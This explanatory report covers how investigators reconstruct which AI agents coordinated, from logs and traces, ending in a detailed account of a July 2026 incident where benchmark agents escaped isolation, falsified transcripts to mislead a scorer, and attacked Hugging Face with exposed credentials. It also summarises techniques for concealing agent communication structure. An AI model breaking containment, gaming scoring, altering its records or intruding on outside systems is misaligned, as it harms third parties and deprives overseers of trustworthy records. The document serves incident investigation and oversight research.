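The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and deploy these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

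These duties do not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

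Even then, the duties may not help much in reconstructing coordination. Article 12 does not mention parent pointers, instance identifiers or messages between agents. Technical standards could add these details, but the European Parliament reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. A general-purpose coding agent may also fall outside the high-risk rules, because the classification depends mainly on a system's intended use and not on how much damage it could do.

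### The two kinds of log, field by field

The table below describes typical logs. Logs from a well-instrumented team of AI agents may contain more than it shows, and poorly kept business logs may contain less.

| Field | Business IT log | AI agent log | Effect on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | An order, invoice or patient number | A trace, session or conversation identifier, or none | The analyst's choice can erase real links or add false ones |
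| Activity | An entry from a fixed list | A general operation name plus free text | Labels are too broad or too varied, and relabelling can change the result |
| Agent | A login, usually stable for years | A role, a saved configuration, a self-chosen name or no name | One agent can look like several, and several can look like one |
| Time | Often one timestamp, sometimes only a date | A start and an end for each span | Overlapping work is easier to recognise if the clocks agree |
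| What started the event | Seldom recorded | Often a parent pointer | Shows which operation ran inside which, but not always who delegated |
| Messages | Recorded in some systems | Recorded by a minority of logging methods | Links between agents often have to come from other evidence |
| Content | Mostly structured fields | Prompts, replies and tool results, if the operator chose to save them | Can show what reached an agent |
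| Files and memory | Documents attached to a case | Reads and writes, if the software logs them | Can reveal contact between agents that never addressed each other |
| Reasoning | None | Sometimes available | Provides leads, but can be incomplete or misleading |
| Protection from the people or agents it describes | Usually separate from the staff | Sometimes within the agent's reach | Needs checking against a copy that the agent could not edit |
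| Repetition | Often thousands of similar cases | Sometimes a single case | Frequencies say little, and reruns may take a different course |

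## How accurately can the structure of an AI agent team be recovered from its traces?

The logs of AI agents often don't record who communicated with whom, but their text may contain clues. For example, one agent may mention another by name or use a figure that only one other agent had. Language models can search long traces for such clues, and several studies in 2026 measured how well this works.

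*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* presents MAScope, a system that helps diagnose why teams of AI agents fail. Its first stage, a trace extractor, recovers the team's communication topology, meaning the overall pattern of who exchanges information with whom. The extractor chooses between four topologies:

- Layered: work passes down a chain of agents.
- Centralised: a hub gives work to the other agents and collects the results.
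- Decentralised: agents deal with one another as equals.
- Shared message pool: agents post to a common store that the others can read.

### How the extractor works

An adapter first turns the log into a stream of messages labelled with their speakers. The researchers wrote adapters for seven agent frameworks. The extractor then takes four steps:

1. Compact and anonymise the trace. The extractor replaces agents' names with placeholders such as P01, so a name like "manager" can't give the structure away. It looks for sentences that suggest interaction, such as those that name two agents together or mention a shared channel. It keeps about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) of text and gives each passage an identifier.
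2. Extract relations. A language model lists up to 24 relations between agents and cites one or two passages for each. The five types are control, use, feedback, reading from a pool, and independent action.
3. Validate and repair. Fixed rules check each relation against the cited passage, including its direction and whether the passage names the other agent or the store. If too many relations fail, or if the text mentions a shared channel but few relations turn up, the model gets one more attempt at the rejected ones. A search for set phrases then adds reads from a pool that the model missed.
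4. Assign a topology. A language model sees only a table of the relations and either picks a topology or abstains. Fixed rules settle the final label. They give priority to reads from a pool where the writer is known, then to independent or mutual activity, then to a lasting chain of delegation, and finally to a one-way flow of information.

In case 1 of the example log, P's assignments to R and C would probably count as control, T's test of C's code as use, and T's fault report as feedback. If P also opened a shared file containing R's findings, that would be a read from a pool. Because of the order of priority in step 4, this one read might be enough to label the whole team a shared message pool.

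The citations let an investigator read the passage behind each relation and reject the relation if the text doesn't support it. The limits on size are a bigger problem, because twenty-four relations can involve at most 48 agents, while some 1,200 agents used the message board in July 2026. An investigator would have to split such a trace into many parts and combine the results, which the study did not test.

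### Results on natural and controlled traces

The researchers tested the extractor on 851 natural traces from an existing collection of runs on three frameworks, and on 408 controlled traces they generated on one framework, LangGraph.

| Traces | Number | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev (layered) | 256 | 211 | 44 | 1 | 82.4% |
| Magentic (centralised) | 165 | 160 | 5 | 0 | 97.0% |
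| MetaGPT (shared message pool) | 430 | 427 | 0 | 3 | 99.3% |
| **All natural traces** | 851 | 798 | 49 | 4 | 93.8% |
| LangGraph, layered | 102 | 89 | 1 | 12 | 87.3% |
| LangGraph, centralised | 102 | 91 | 11 | 0 | 89.2% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 102 | 74 | 12 | 16 | 72.5% |
| LangGraph, shared message pool | 102 | 58 | 26 | 18 | 56.9% |
| **All controlled traces** | 408 | 312 | 50 | 46 | 76.5% |

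The 76.5% figure from the controlled traces is the better guide to performance on an unfamiliar system. In the natural traces, each framework has only one topology, so an extractor could correctly label every MetaGPT trace "shared message pool" just by recognising MetaGPT's message style. Placeholders hide the agents' names but not other features typical of a framework. The controlled traces remove this shortcut because all four topologies use the same code, log format and agent identifiers, and differ only in the connections between the agents and their patterns of repetition.

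The natural traces were also easier because the researchers included a trace only if the framework's own papers, a published survey and votes by language models all gave it the same topology. The collection therefore probably lacks traces whose structure is hard to see.

The choice of language model does not explain the gap. The extractor used GPT-5.4 on the natural traces and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the controlled ones, but GPT-5.4 did about as well as Sonnet on a sample of the controlled traces, with 31 of 40 correct. The decentralised teams, which the natural collection lacks, do not explain the gap either. Without them, accuracy on the controlled traces is 238/306 ≈ 78%.

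Most of the drop comes from shared message pools, where accuracy fell from 99.3% to 56.9%. Even among the 84 of these traces on which the extractor did not abstain, it was right about only 58 (69%). This low accuracy matters for incidents like the July 2026 attack.

About seven-eighths of the traces in the controlled test contained a deliberately injected fault, which may have made the structure harder to recognise. Still, the 76.5% accuracy is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so traces contain information about how a team is organised.

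### A correct label can hide wrong links

All these figures measure whether the extractor found the right overall pattern. The researchers did not score the individual relations, and an extractor can identify the pattern correctly while getting many of those relations wrong.

For example, "centralised" is a fair description of case 1, since P assigned the work and wrote the report. A map based on that label would link P with R, C and T in both directions. Four of those six links are real, but P and T never interacted in case 1, and the map omits both links between C and T. Precision and recall are both 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

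The ground truth is also limited because it comes from each team's declared design rather than a record of what the agents did. Most errors on natural traces involved ChatDev, where the extractor sometimes classified a layered chain as a centralised team because the first agent had coordinated more than the design specified. The evaluation counts these answers as wrong, but some may describe the run better than the design does.

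Undeclared contact is the more serious gap. If two agents had passed information through a file that was not in the design, the ground truth would not include that link, and an extractor that missed it would lose no points. An investigator therefore can't learn from the results how often the method would find contact that the developers had not planned.

### Inferring single links from content

To establish a single link from A to B, an analyst can look for evidence in B's output that B had seen A's. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CIA*, a study of whether outsiders could infer the structure of a proprietary system. They gave a language model a ranking of the evidence, which the table applies to the example team.

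| Confidence in a link from A to B | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | B refers to A or to A's work | C mentions the task that P set |
| 80–100% | B uses something A made and couldn't have acted without it | T runs C's code |
| 50–79% | B uses information or a plan that only A provided | P's report contains a figure that only R had found |
| 50–79% | B's wording or subject closely matches A's | C's code reuses unusual names from R's findings |
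| 50–79% | B answers A's question or carries out A's task | C repairs the fault that T described |
| Below 50% | B acts after A but could have produced the same output alone | C writes a standard routine after R's search |

The percentages were instructions to the model. The study did not measure how often each kind of evidence was right, so an investigator shouldn't read them as probabilities.

Information that only one agent had, and that later appears in another's output, deserves more weight as evidence of contact than similar wording, although the ranking puts them in the same band. Two agents that run on the same model and work on the same task often write alike without contact. The analyst still has to rule out other sources for the shared information, such as P's instructions, a website or the model's training. A random file name that appears first in R's output and then in C's is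 therefore better evidence than a fact that both could have looked up.

Wu and colleagues measured how much shared wording can mislead. Their method turns each agent's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then separates what all the outputs have in common from what is specific to each one. It infers a link if the specific parts are similar enough, and takes the direction from the order in which the agents finished:

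link from *i* to *j* if Sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ 0.5 and *i* finished before *j*

*z* is the specific part of an agent's output and Sim is a measure of similarity. A language model helps train the method by picking the few most likely links.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real link gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The full method averaged 0.87 over 12 combinations of team design and task. Without the step that separates out the common content, AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, so raw text similarity is very weak evidence of contact.

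GPT-5 rated every possible link from the text alone and scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The links it was most confident about were more reliable, especially the top three. Stronger models have appeared since, so the range may be out of date. The pattern still suggests asking a language model for a few well-supported links and checking those by hand.

The best results, AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99, came from teams that averaged about 3.1 agents and 3.1 links, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on larger teams. Three agents have only three possible links that run forward in time, so nearly every possible link was real and the method had few false ones to rule out. The largest teams averaged seven agents and nine links, out of 21 possible, and the AUC for them was 0.83.

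False links would be a greater problem in a larger group. Suppose that 100 agents each finish one piece of work, which gives 4,950 possible forward links, and that 200 of these are real. A method that finds 90% of the real links and wrongly accepts 10% of the others would report 180 real links and 475 false ones, a precision of 0.27.

The agents in the study also had instructions to review earlier agents' outputs and include them in their own, which made the outputs more dependent on each other than they would be in many ordinary logs. Each agent produced only one output, so the method as tested could not recover a back-and-forth exchange like the one between C and T in case 1. An investigator could apply the same idea to individual messages instead of whole agents.

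### Text that misleads

Companies may want to hide the structure of their agent teams from competitors, and researchers have developed ways to do it. These methods also show how an investigator could get the structure wrong.

Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, added decoy messages between agents that would not otherwise communicate. They compared the inferred links with the real design using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With the decoys, F1 fell from over 0.87 to about 0.62 for a best-case version of the method by Wu and colleagues, and from over 0.62 to below 0.38 for GPT-5.4.

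Trying to filter out the decoys before inferring the links lowered the scores for those links further. A language model asked to identify the decoys achieved an F1 of only 0.39, little better than chance, and both filters the researchers tried also threw out many genuine messages.

The agents do receive these decoys, so a link inferred from one is correct in the narrow sense that information reached the other agent. But the researchers chose decoys that barely changed what the receiving agents produced. An investigator might therefore prove that two agents communicated and still be wrong to conclude that this affected the work.

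*Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different defence, which leaves communication between the agents unchanged but alters the outputs that outsiders see. It adds plausible signs of contact between agents that had none and rewrites passages that would reveal real contact. Investigators who rely on the content of these outputs could identify the wrong agents. They can avoid this by obtaining the original inputs and outputs from the operator, since only the version shown to outsiders is altered.

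### Process mining on AI agents' runs

Process mining doesn't need a language model to read the text if the log already records agents and activities. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied it to a calculator built from three AI agents. A manager was supposed to delegate, a decomposer to break up expressions with parentheses, and a calculator agent to do the arithmetic with tools. The researchers ran the system 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5.

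They extracted every tool call with its time, treated each run as a case, and labeled each activity with the agent's name and the tool's name. This keeps "manager adds" separate from "calculator adds", whereas a label like `execute_tool` would merge them. They then drew one map showing how often each activity followed another, and a second that used the times of the activities to infer which depended on which.

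The maps showed that the manager had done arithmetic itself in most runs, although its instructions forbade it to call tools. The calculator agent also sometimes used the tool for parentheses because the language model had added parentheses to a sum that had none. The manager still sometimes used tools after the researchers gave it an empty list of them, and stopped only when they also made its instructions stricter.

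This evidence is useful to an investigator because the log showed behaviour that contradicted the declared design. A method would get no credit for such a finding in a test like MAScope's, which uses the design as the ground truth. But the log contained only tool calls, not the messages or assignments between agents, so it could show that the manager did work it should have delegated, but not what the manager told the other agents when it did delegate.

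Conformance checking compares a log against a prescribed model, and *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts it to AI agents that use tools. In one of its examples, an agent correctly answers a question about code in two runs, but in one of them it never retrieves the material it was meant to consult. For coordination, the prescribed model could list the permitted contacts, and any recorded contact outside the list would deserve a closer look. This would miss any contact that the log did not record.

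Fournier and colleagues also worked out how many runs they needed. To estimate the share *p* of runs that take a certain branch, within a margin of error *E*, the number of runs is

*n* = *Z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *Z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. At one branching point, they had 122 runs and needed about 157 for a margin of five percentage points. Rare behaviour requires more. To have a 95% chance of seeing a branch that occurs in a share *p* of runs, *n* must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ < 0.05. For *p* = 1%, that means 299 runs.

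The second formula matters when investigators rerun an incident. If two agents make contact in 1% of runs, there is about a 61% chance that they won't make contact in any of fifty reruns. So if a contact doesn't appear in a few dozen reruns, that is weak evidence that it didn't happen in the original run.

However, having more runs does not guarantee a clear picture of the structure. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tried standard process-mining algorithms on twelve public collections of agent traces. Precision against the log ranged from 0.00 to 0.80, because the algorithms tended to produce "flower models", which allow almost any activity to follow any other. A simpler model, with one state per activity plus a starting state, had only 7 to 43 states and still allowed nearly every step in traces that were not used to build it.

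On a set of customer-service tasks, one such model fitted the runs of four different language models perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the software around an agent shapes its sequence of steps more than the language model does. This evidence is limited because they built the model from all four sets of runs, so it could already include some of the differences between them. But if they are right, two agents in the same software may follow the same steps without any contact, so an investigator should not treat matching sequences as a sign of coordination.

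How analysts define a map's nodes can also hide the agents. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) mine traces in OpenTelemetry's format and treat all model calls with the same system prompt as one node, even if different agents made them. They then compare successful and failed runs at each node and add corrections to its prompt. This raised an agent's accuracy on GAIA, a set of research tasks, from 70% to as much as 79%.

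That result shows that traces contain information about why runs fail, but it does not test whether the map shows the right contacts. Treating all copies with the same prompt as one node suits prompt repair, since they all need the same correction. In an incident investigation, it would hide exchanges between copies, as grouping agents by type does.

Mapping how data moves between steps can preserve some links that a map of the steps alone loses. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) convert chronological logs into graphs that connect each tool call with the data it used and produced. When they ran their prototype on real traces, they found dependencies that the logs had obscured. Like an object-centric log, such a graph could show the link R→P in case 1, but only if the software had recorded what each agent read and wrote.

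## How did investigators establish who took part in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack?

Researchers have mostly tested the methods described so far on small teams, simulations and office logs. The attack on Hugging Face posed the same problem with over a thousand AI agents. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on what its agents had done. The same day, Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, published an independent investigation based on six days at OpenAI's offices.

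The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them apart. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the agents' message board were among these.

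Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Over the following days, agents got around their isolation and altered some records of their own actions. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, most hoping to learn how the test's scoring program worked. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

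### Tying the attack to OpenAI

OpenAI found out that the attackers were its agents before anyone knew which of its agents were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The activity at first seemed unrelated to the intrusion.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its response to the attack. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

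The server name is the best of these clues because it points to OpenAI's own systems. A matching credential is weaker evidence if it was exposed on the internet, since an unrelated attacker could have found it too. Together, the matches left little doubt about where the attack came from, but investigators could not use them to tell the agents that took part from the tens of thousands of others.

### Two sets of records

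To identify individual agents, Wijk and colleagues combined a copy of the message board with transcripts of the agents' runs.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million entries, and about 1.2 million of them began with the two letters agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of files, because agents had to split anything long into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators reassembled the files and sorted the other messages by type. They also examined the unmarked entries with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that those were not deliberate communication.

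The transcripts covered about 1,300 runs and included the agents' reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. The board showed what agents had posted and under what name. It did not show which run had written a message or who had read it, but investigators could find both in the transcripts.

OpenAI did not give Wijk and colleagues most of the transcripts until their third visit. It had planned a single visit but invited them back twice.

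| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | A first outline of events |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Tracing messages to agents and rebuilding timestamps |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Consistent agent names, the large joint projects and the altered transcripts |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This kind of search is more likely to find agents that carried out visible steps of the attack, and can miss agents that supplied information or assigned work.

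The investigators discovered how much was missing from the 285 transcripts by trying to trace messages on the board back to their writers. In a random sample of messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three in the transcripts. OpenAI later found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

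For the third visit, OpenAI searched all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's address followed by the two-letter marker, and found 1,196 that contained it. Of these, 1,074 came from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. This simpler rule selects agents by their contact with the shared channel and not by what they did afterwards, so it is much better suited to finding who worked with whom. It can also identify agents that only read the board.

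### Matching messages to runs

To check the larger set, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the board, excluding files. They had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each message, and try other methods if the first search failed.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the run and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely run, but its transcript ended before the message appeared | 3 |
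| Found the run, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely run, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found a run that had probably written a script that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no run | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, so one of the counts must be wrong, but this barely affects the result. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. With one untraced message in a sample of 100, agents missing from the dataset could still have produced up to about 5% of the messages.

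The test also sampled messages rather than agents, so an agent that posted a thousand times was far more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted once. A few agents that rarely posted could be missing even if nearly all the messages have a known writer.

When a reset returned an agent's working environment and memory to an earlier state, the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent sent both messages in the third row, and in its reasoning it mentioned messages of its own that it did not remember sending. In this case the board was a better record of what the agent had done than either its transcript or its memory.

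The investigators made a more serious error about names. Agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841. A later agent with the same task took over its work and became a leading coordinator under the name PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the last part). During their first two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of one of the agents' joint projects. An analyst who made this mistake with an event log would record an agent as an activity and leave the coordinator off the map.

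With the fuller dataset from the third visit, the investigators could for the first time trace almost any message to a run. This confirmed that a name usually belonged to one agent. In one exception, on 13 July, an agent accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages by the end of that day. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which run held that key.

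To link two agents, the investigators had to know who read a message as well as who wrote it. To find the readers, they had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in sections, each as long as the agent's model could take in at once. For each section, Sol listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, with each message's type and a short summary. A message counted as read only if the agent did something with it beyond seeing it. The investigators then matched the messages written with the messages read.

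The resulting database has about 110,000 messages, roughly 50% more than the board itself. Wijk and colleagues attribute the surplus to duplicates and, probably more often, to messages that agents tried and failed to post. The limits of five and ten also exclude less important contacts. A link in this database is therefore fairly good evidence that two agents communicated, if the message appears on the board, but a missing link is weak evidence that they had no contact.

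### Rebuilding the time of each action

The transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The order of actions was usually clear within a run but not between runs, so investigators could not tell whether an agent had joined the attack before or after reading about it on the board.

The investigators looked for points at which an agent had seen the real time, for example in the output of a command that prints the date. They then spaced the steps between two such points evenly. If step *a* happened at time *t*ₐ and step *b* at time *t*_b, their estimate for a step *k* between them was

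*t*ₖ = *t*ₐ + (*t*_b − *t*ₐ) × (*k* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 240. The formula puts step 220 at 10:05. But if step 201 was a nine-minute download, step 220 happened after 10:09.

To measure the error, Wijk and colleagues hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These tests understate the method's error, because known times tend to cluster and each hidden time had others nearby. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read directly from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

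The main events also match OpenAI's own timeline.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| Agents first extract data from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Agents first run code on Hugging Face's systems | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

This agreement is reassuring, but the accounts are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. The accounts also differ on other points, such as the number of working credentials in the first event, where Wijk and colleagues mention two and OpenAI counts 14.

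OpenAI's account and that of Wijk and colleagues differ by about seven hours on when the message board began. OpenAI dates the first entry after a rebuild of the system to 16:01 on 8 July, and Wijk and colleagues date the main board to about 23:00. They probably dated different events. Wijk and colleagues report that the founder made some test entries about seven hours before it posted its first message to other agents. If OpenAI's 16:01 entry was one of those tests, both times are right, and the accounts disagree only on whether a test entry counts as communication.

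Errors of a few seconds or minutes don't matter much for assignments that agents passed on over several hours, but they matter more for methods that rely on which event came next. The board received a message or file every six seconds on average, so two more would normally have appeared within 12 seconds. The board recorded when agents posted, but the times when they read messages come from the reconstruction.

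### Who counted as a participant?

An agent could use the board without joining the attack. One agent saw that another was probably uploading malicious data to Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Counting every agent that used the board would have included this one.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or clearly aided the attack, such as by looking for exposed credentials. The model listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The figure of about 700 participants comes from this search.

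The definition of taking part is broad enough to include an agent that only searched the internet for credentials, as well as the agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's systems. So "700 agents took part" means that about 700 did something towards the attack, not that 700 broke into the company.

The investigators give no error rate for this search, and some of the eleven others they ran on the full dataset produced false hits and missed real cases. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The search for altered transcripts missed an alteration by the board's founder. OpenAI's report does not include a count of agents, so the figures of 1,200 and 700 both come from one investigation and are best read as approximate.

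The 700 participants included most of the agents that were already on the board. Of 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Even if all 533 had joined, at least 160 or so other agents must have taken part, and many agents did arrive during the attack.

Far fewer seem to have joined because another agent told them to. The investigators had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour on 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

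| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring program or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| A direct assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, at most a quarter of these decisions to join resulted from delegation. The other agents may have read about the attack and decided for themselves that it would be useful. A map of the attack therefore should not show all 700 participants as subordinates of a few leaders.

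Some individual links between agents have better evidence than any of these totals. OpenAI describes a GPT-5.6 agent that took a Hugging Face production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. The credential came from another agent's break-in, and the GPT-5.6 agent could not have guessed it, so its use establishes communication between the two.

### The tree of assignments

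The agent PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from closer to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. They then sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work from this coordinator, either directly or through a chain of other agents.

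The investigators do not explain step by step how they traced these chains. The database of writers and readers would have supplied the individual links, since it records which messages were assignments. In a sound chain, each agent must have received its assignment before passing work on, and the work it passed on must belong to that assignment.

Suppose agent A gave agent B a task at 09:00, and the coordinator gave A a task at 10:00. In a graph of these messages, the arrows lead from the coordinator through A to B, but A wrote to B before receiving the coordinator's task, so it cannot have been passing that task on. If A had written to B at 11:00, the order would fit, but A might still have been asking for help with something else.

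Nine out of 30 is 30%, but with such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, or roughly 180 to 590 of the 1,200 agents. An agent that received an assignment also may not have carried it out.

The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues adds a figure titled "Tree of assignments given to 30 randomly selected downstream agents". This seems to describe a different sample from the one in the text. A sample made up only of downstream agents can't be used to estimate how common they were, so the count of nine out of 30 makes sense only if the sample was drawn from all the agents.

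A tree of assignments can also hide where an idea came from. On 9 July, an agent called 49903 proposed a way for agents to collect information about the scoring program just before they finished. Several agents tried it, but interest then faded. The coordinator later read their reports, revived the project and put a series of agents in charge of it. Those agents recruited others, and one of the recruits obtained part of the information on 11 July. The tree would show the coordinator at the top of this project and omit 49903, because 49903 had not assigned the work to anyone.

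Other agents directed most of the work in the attack on Hugging Face, though the coordinator sent some related assignments. The board's founder had prompted the first search for credentials, and an agent called 38148c found them. Wijk and colleagues think an agent called MARB051 gave 38148c this job, because 38148c's reasoning mentioned a need to report to "MARB". They say they are unsure, since they added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices and could no longer check it. On a map of which agents worked together, that link should look different from one supported by a recorded assignment and reply.

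### Other channels, altered records and unreliable analysts

The copy of the board did not contain everything the agents sent one another. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents also used an earlier board, two further boards in the same internal system and at least two places on the open internet. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within that internal system, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. Their searches of the transcripts suggested that the outside channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. The missing messages hardly matter for most of the 1,200 agents, but two agents that appear unconnected could have exchanged messages in one of those other places.

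Agents might also have changed the board before OpenAI copied it. The transcripts show agents trying to edit or delete messages, and Wijk and colleagues saw none succeed. But OpenAI made its copy on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control over the system that held the board. The investigators consider tampering unlikely, but they cannot exclude it because they had no transcripts from that day.

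At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that agents had produced on purpose. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to mislead the automated scoring program, not people. More careful alterations would have been harder to find. According to Cotra, the investigators discovered the false entries only on their second-to-last day.

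OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas Wijk and colleagues found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the transcripts came from a different log, but neither report explains the difference. An investigator should ask which log a transcript came from and compare it with a record that the agent could not change. For messages, that record can be a copy of the board, if the agents did not alter it too.

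The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis did not clearly identify a deceptive action as malicious.

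This last tendency could distort a map of who worked with whom. Wijk and colleagues suspect that their AI agents may have made the attackers seem better coordinated than they were. A chain of assignments that looks orderly in such a summary may have been messier in the transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped investigate the attack, had also taken part in it, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Commenters on the forum LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that this method would fail if the model sided with the agents it was investigating. One of the investigators wrote, in a thread archived by the newsletter The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage, but the report says they could not rule it out. Repeating the main searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

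OpenAI set the period the investigation covered. It agreed the seven questions with the investigators, who added one of them at OpenAI's request. It could also remove non-public information from the text. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### What would process mining have found?

Neither investigation used process mining, so the comparison below is a separate analysis based on what they published. One LessWrong commenter worried that misaligned coordination might not be obvious from any single transcript. Process mining has the same problem if the analyst treats each run as a case.

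The exchange between the board's founder and the coordinator shows why. The table lists a simplified version of it, in order of time.

| Event | Agent | Activity | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | Coordinator | Asks the founder for its notes | m1 |
| h2 | Founder | Reads the request | m1 |
| h3 | Founder | Posts its notes | m2 |
| h4 | Coordinator | Reads the notes | m2 |
| h5 | Coordinator | Assigns work to agent 51757 | m3 |

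If each run is its own case, the founder's trace is h2, h3 and the coordinator's is h1, h4, h5. As in the earlier example where each agent had its own conversation, neither the counts nor Agent Miner would show any contact. For the whole incident, the map would be about 1,200 unconnected points, with a recall of 0.

Defining a case differently helps only a little. Grouping runs by task would put the founder and the coordinator together, because they had the same ExploitGym task. But it would also include any copies that never found the board, and it would separate the hundreds of agents that worked together despite having different tasks.

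If the analyst treated the whole board as one case, all 719,400 possible pairs of the 1,200 agents would count as having worked together. Direct succession would mostly link agents that happened to post one after the other.

An object-centric log, in which an event can relate to any number of shared objects, would show links between runs if it recorded the board as a shared object. The simplest rule would give each agent that opened the board an incoming link from every agent that had already posted, but this would produce too many links. Six hours after the first message, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages, so the next agent to open the board would have had 76 incoming links even if it used only one message.

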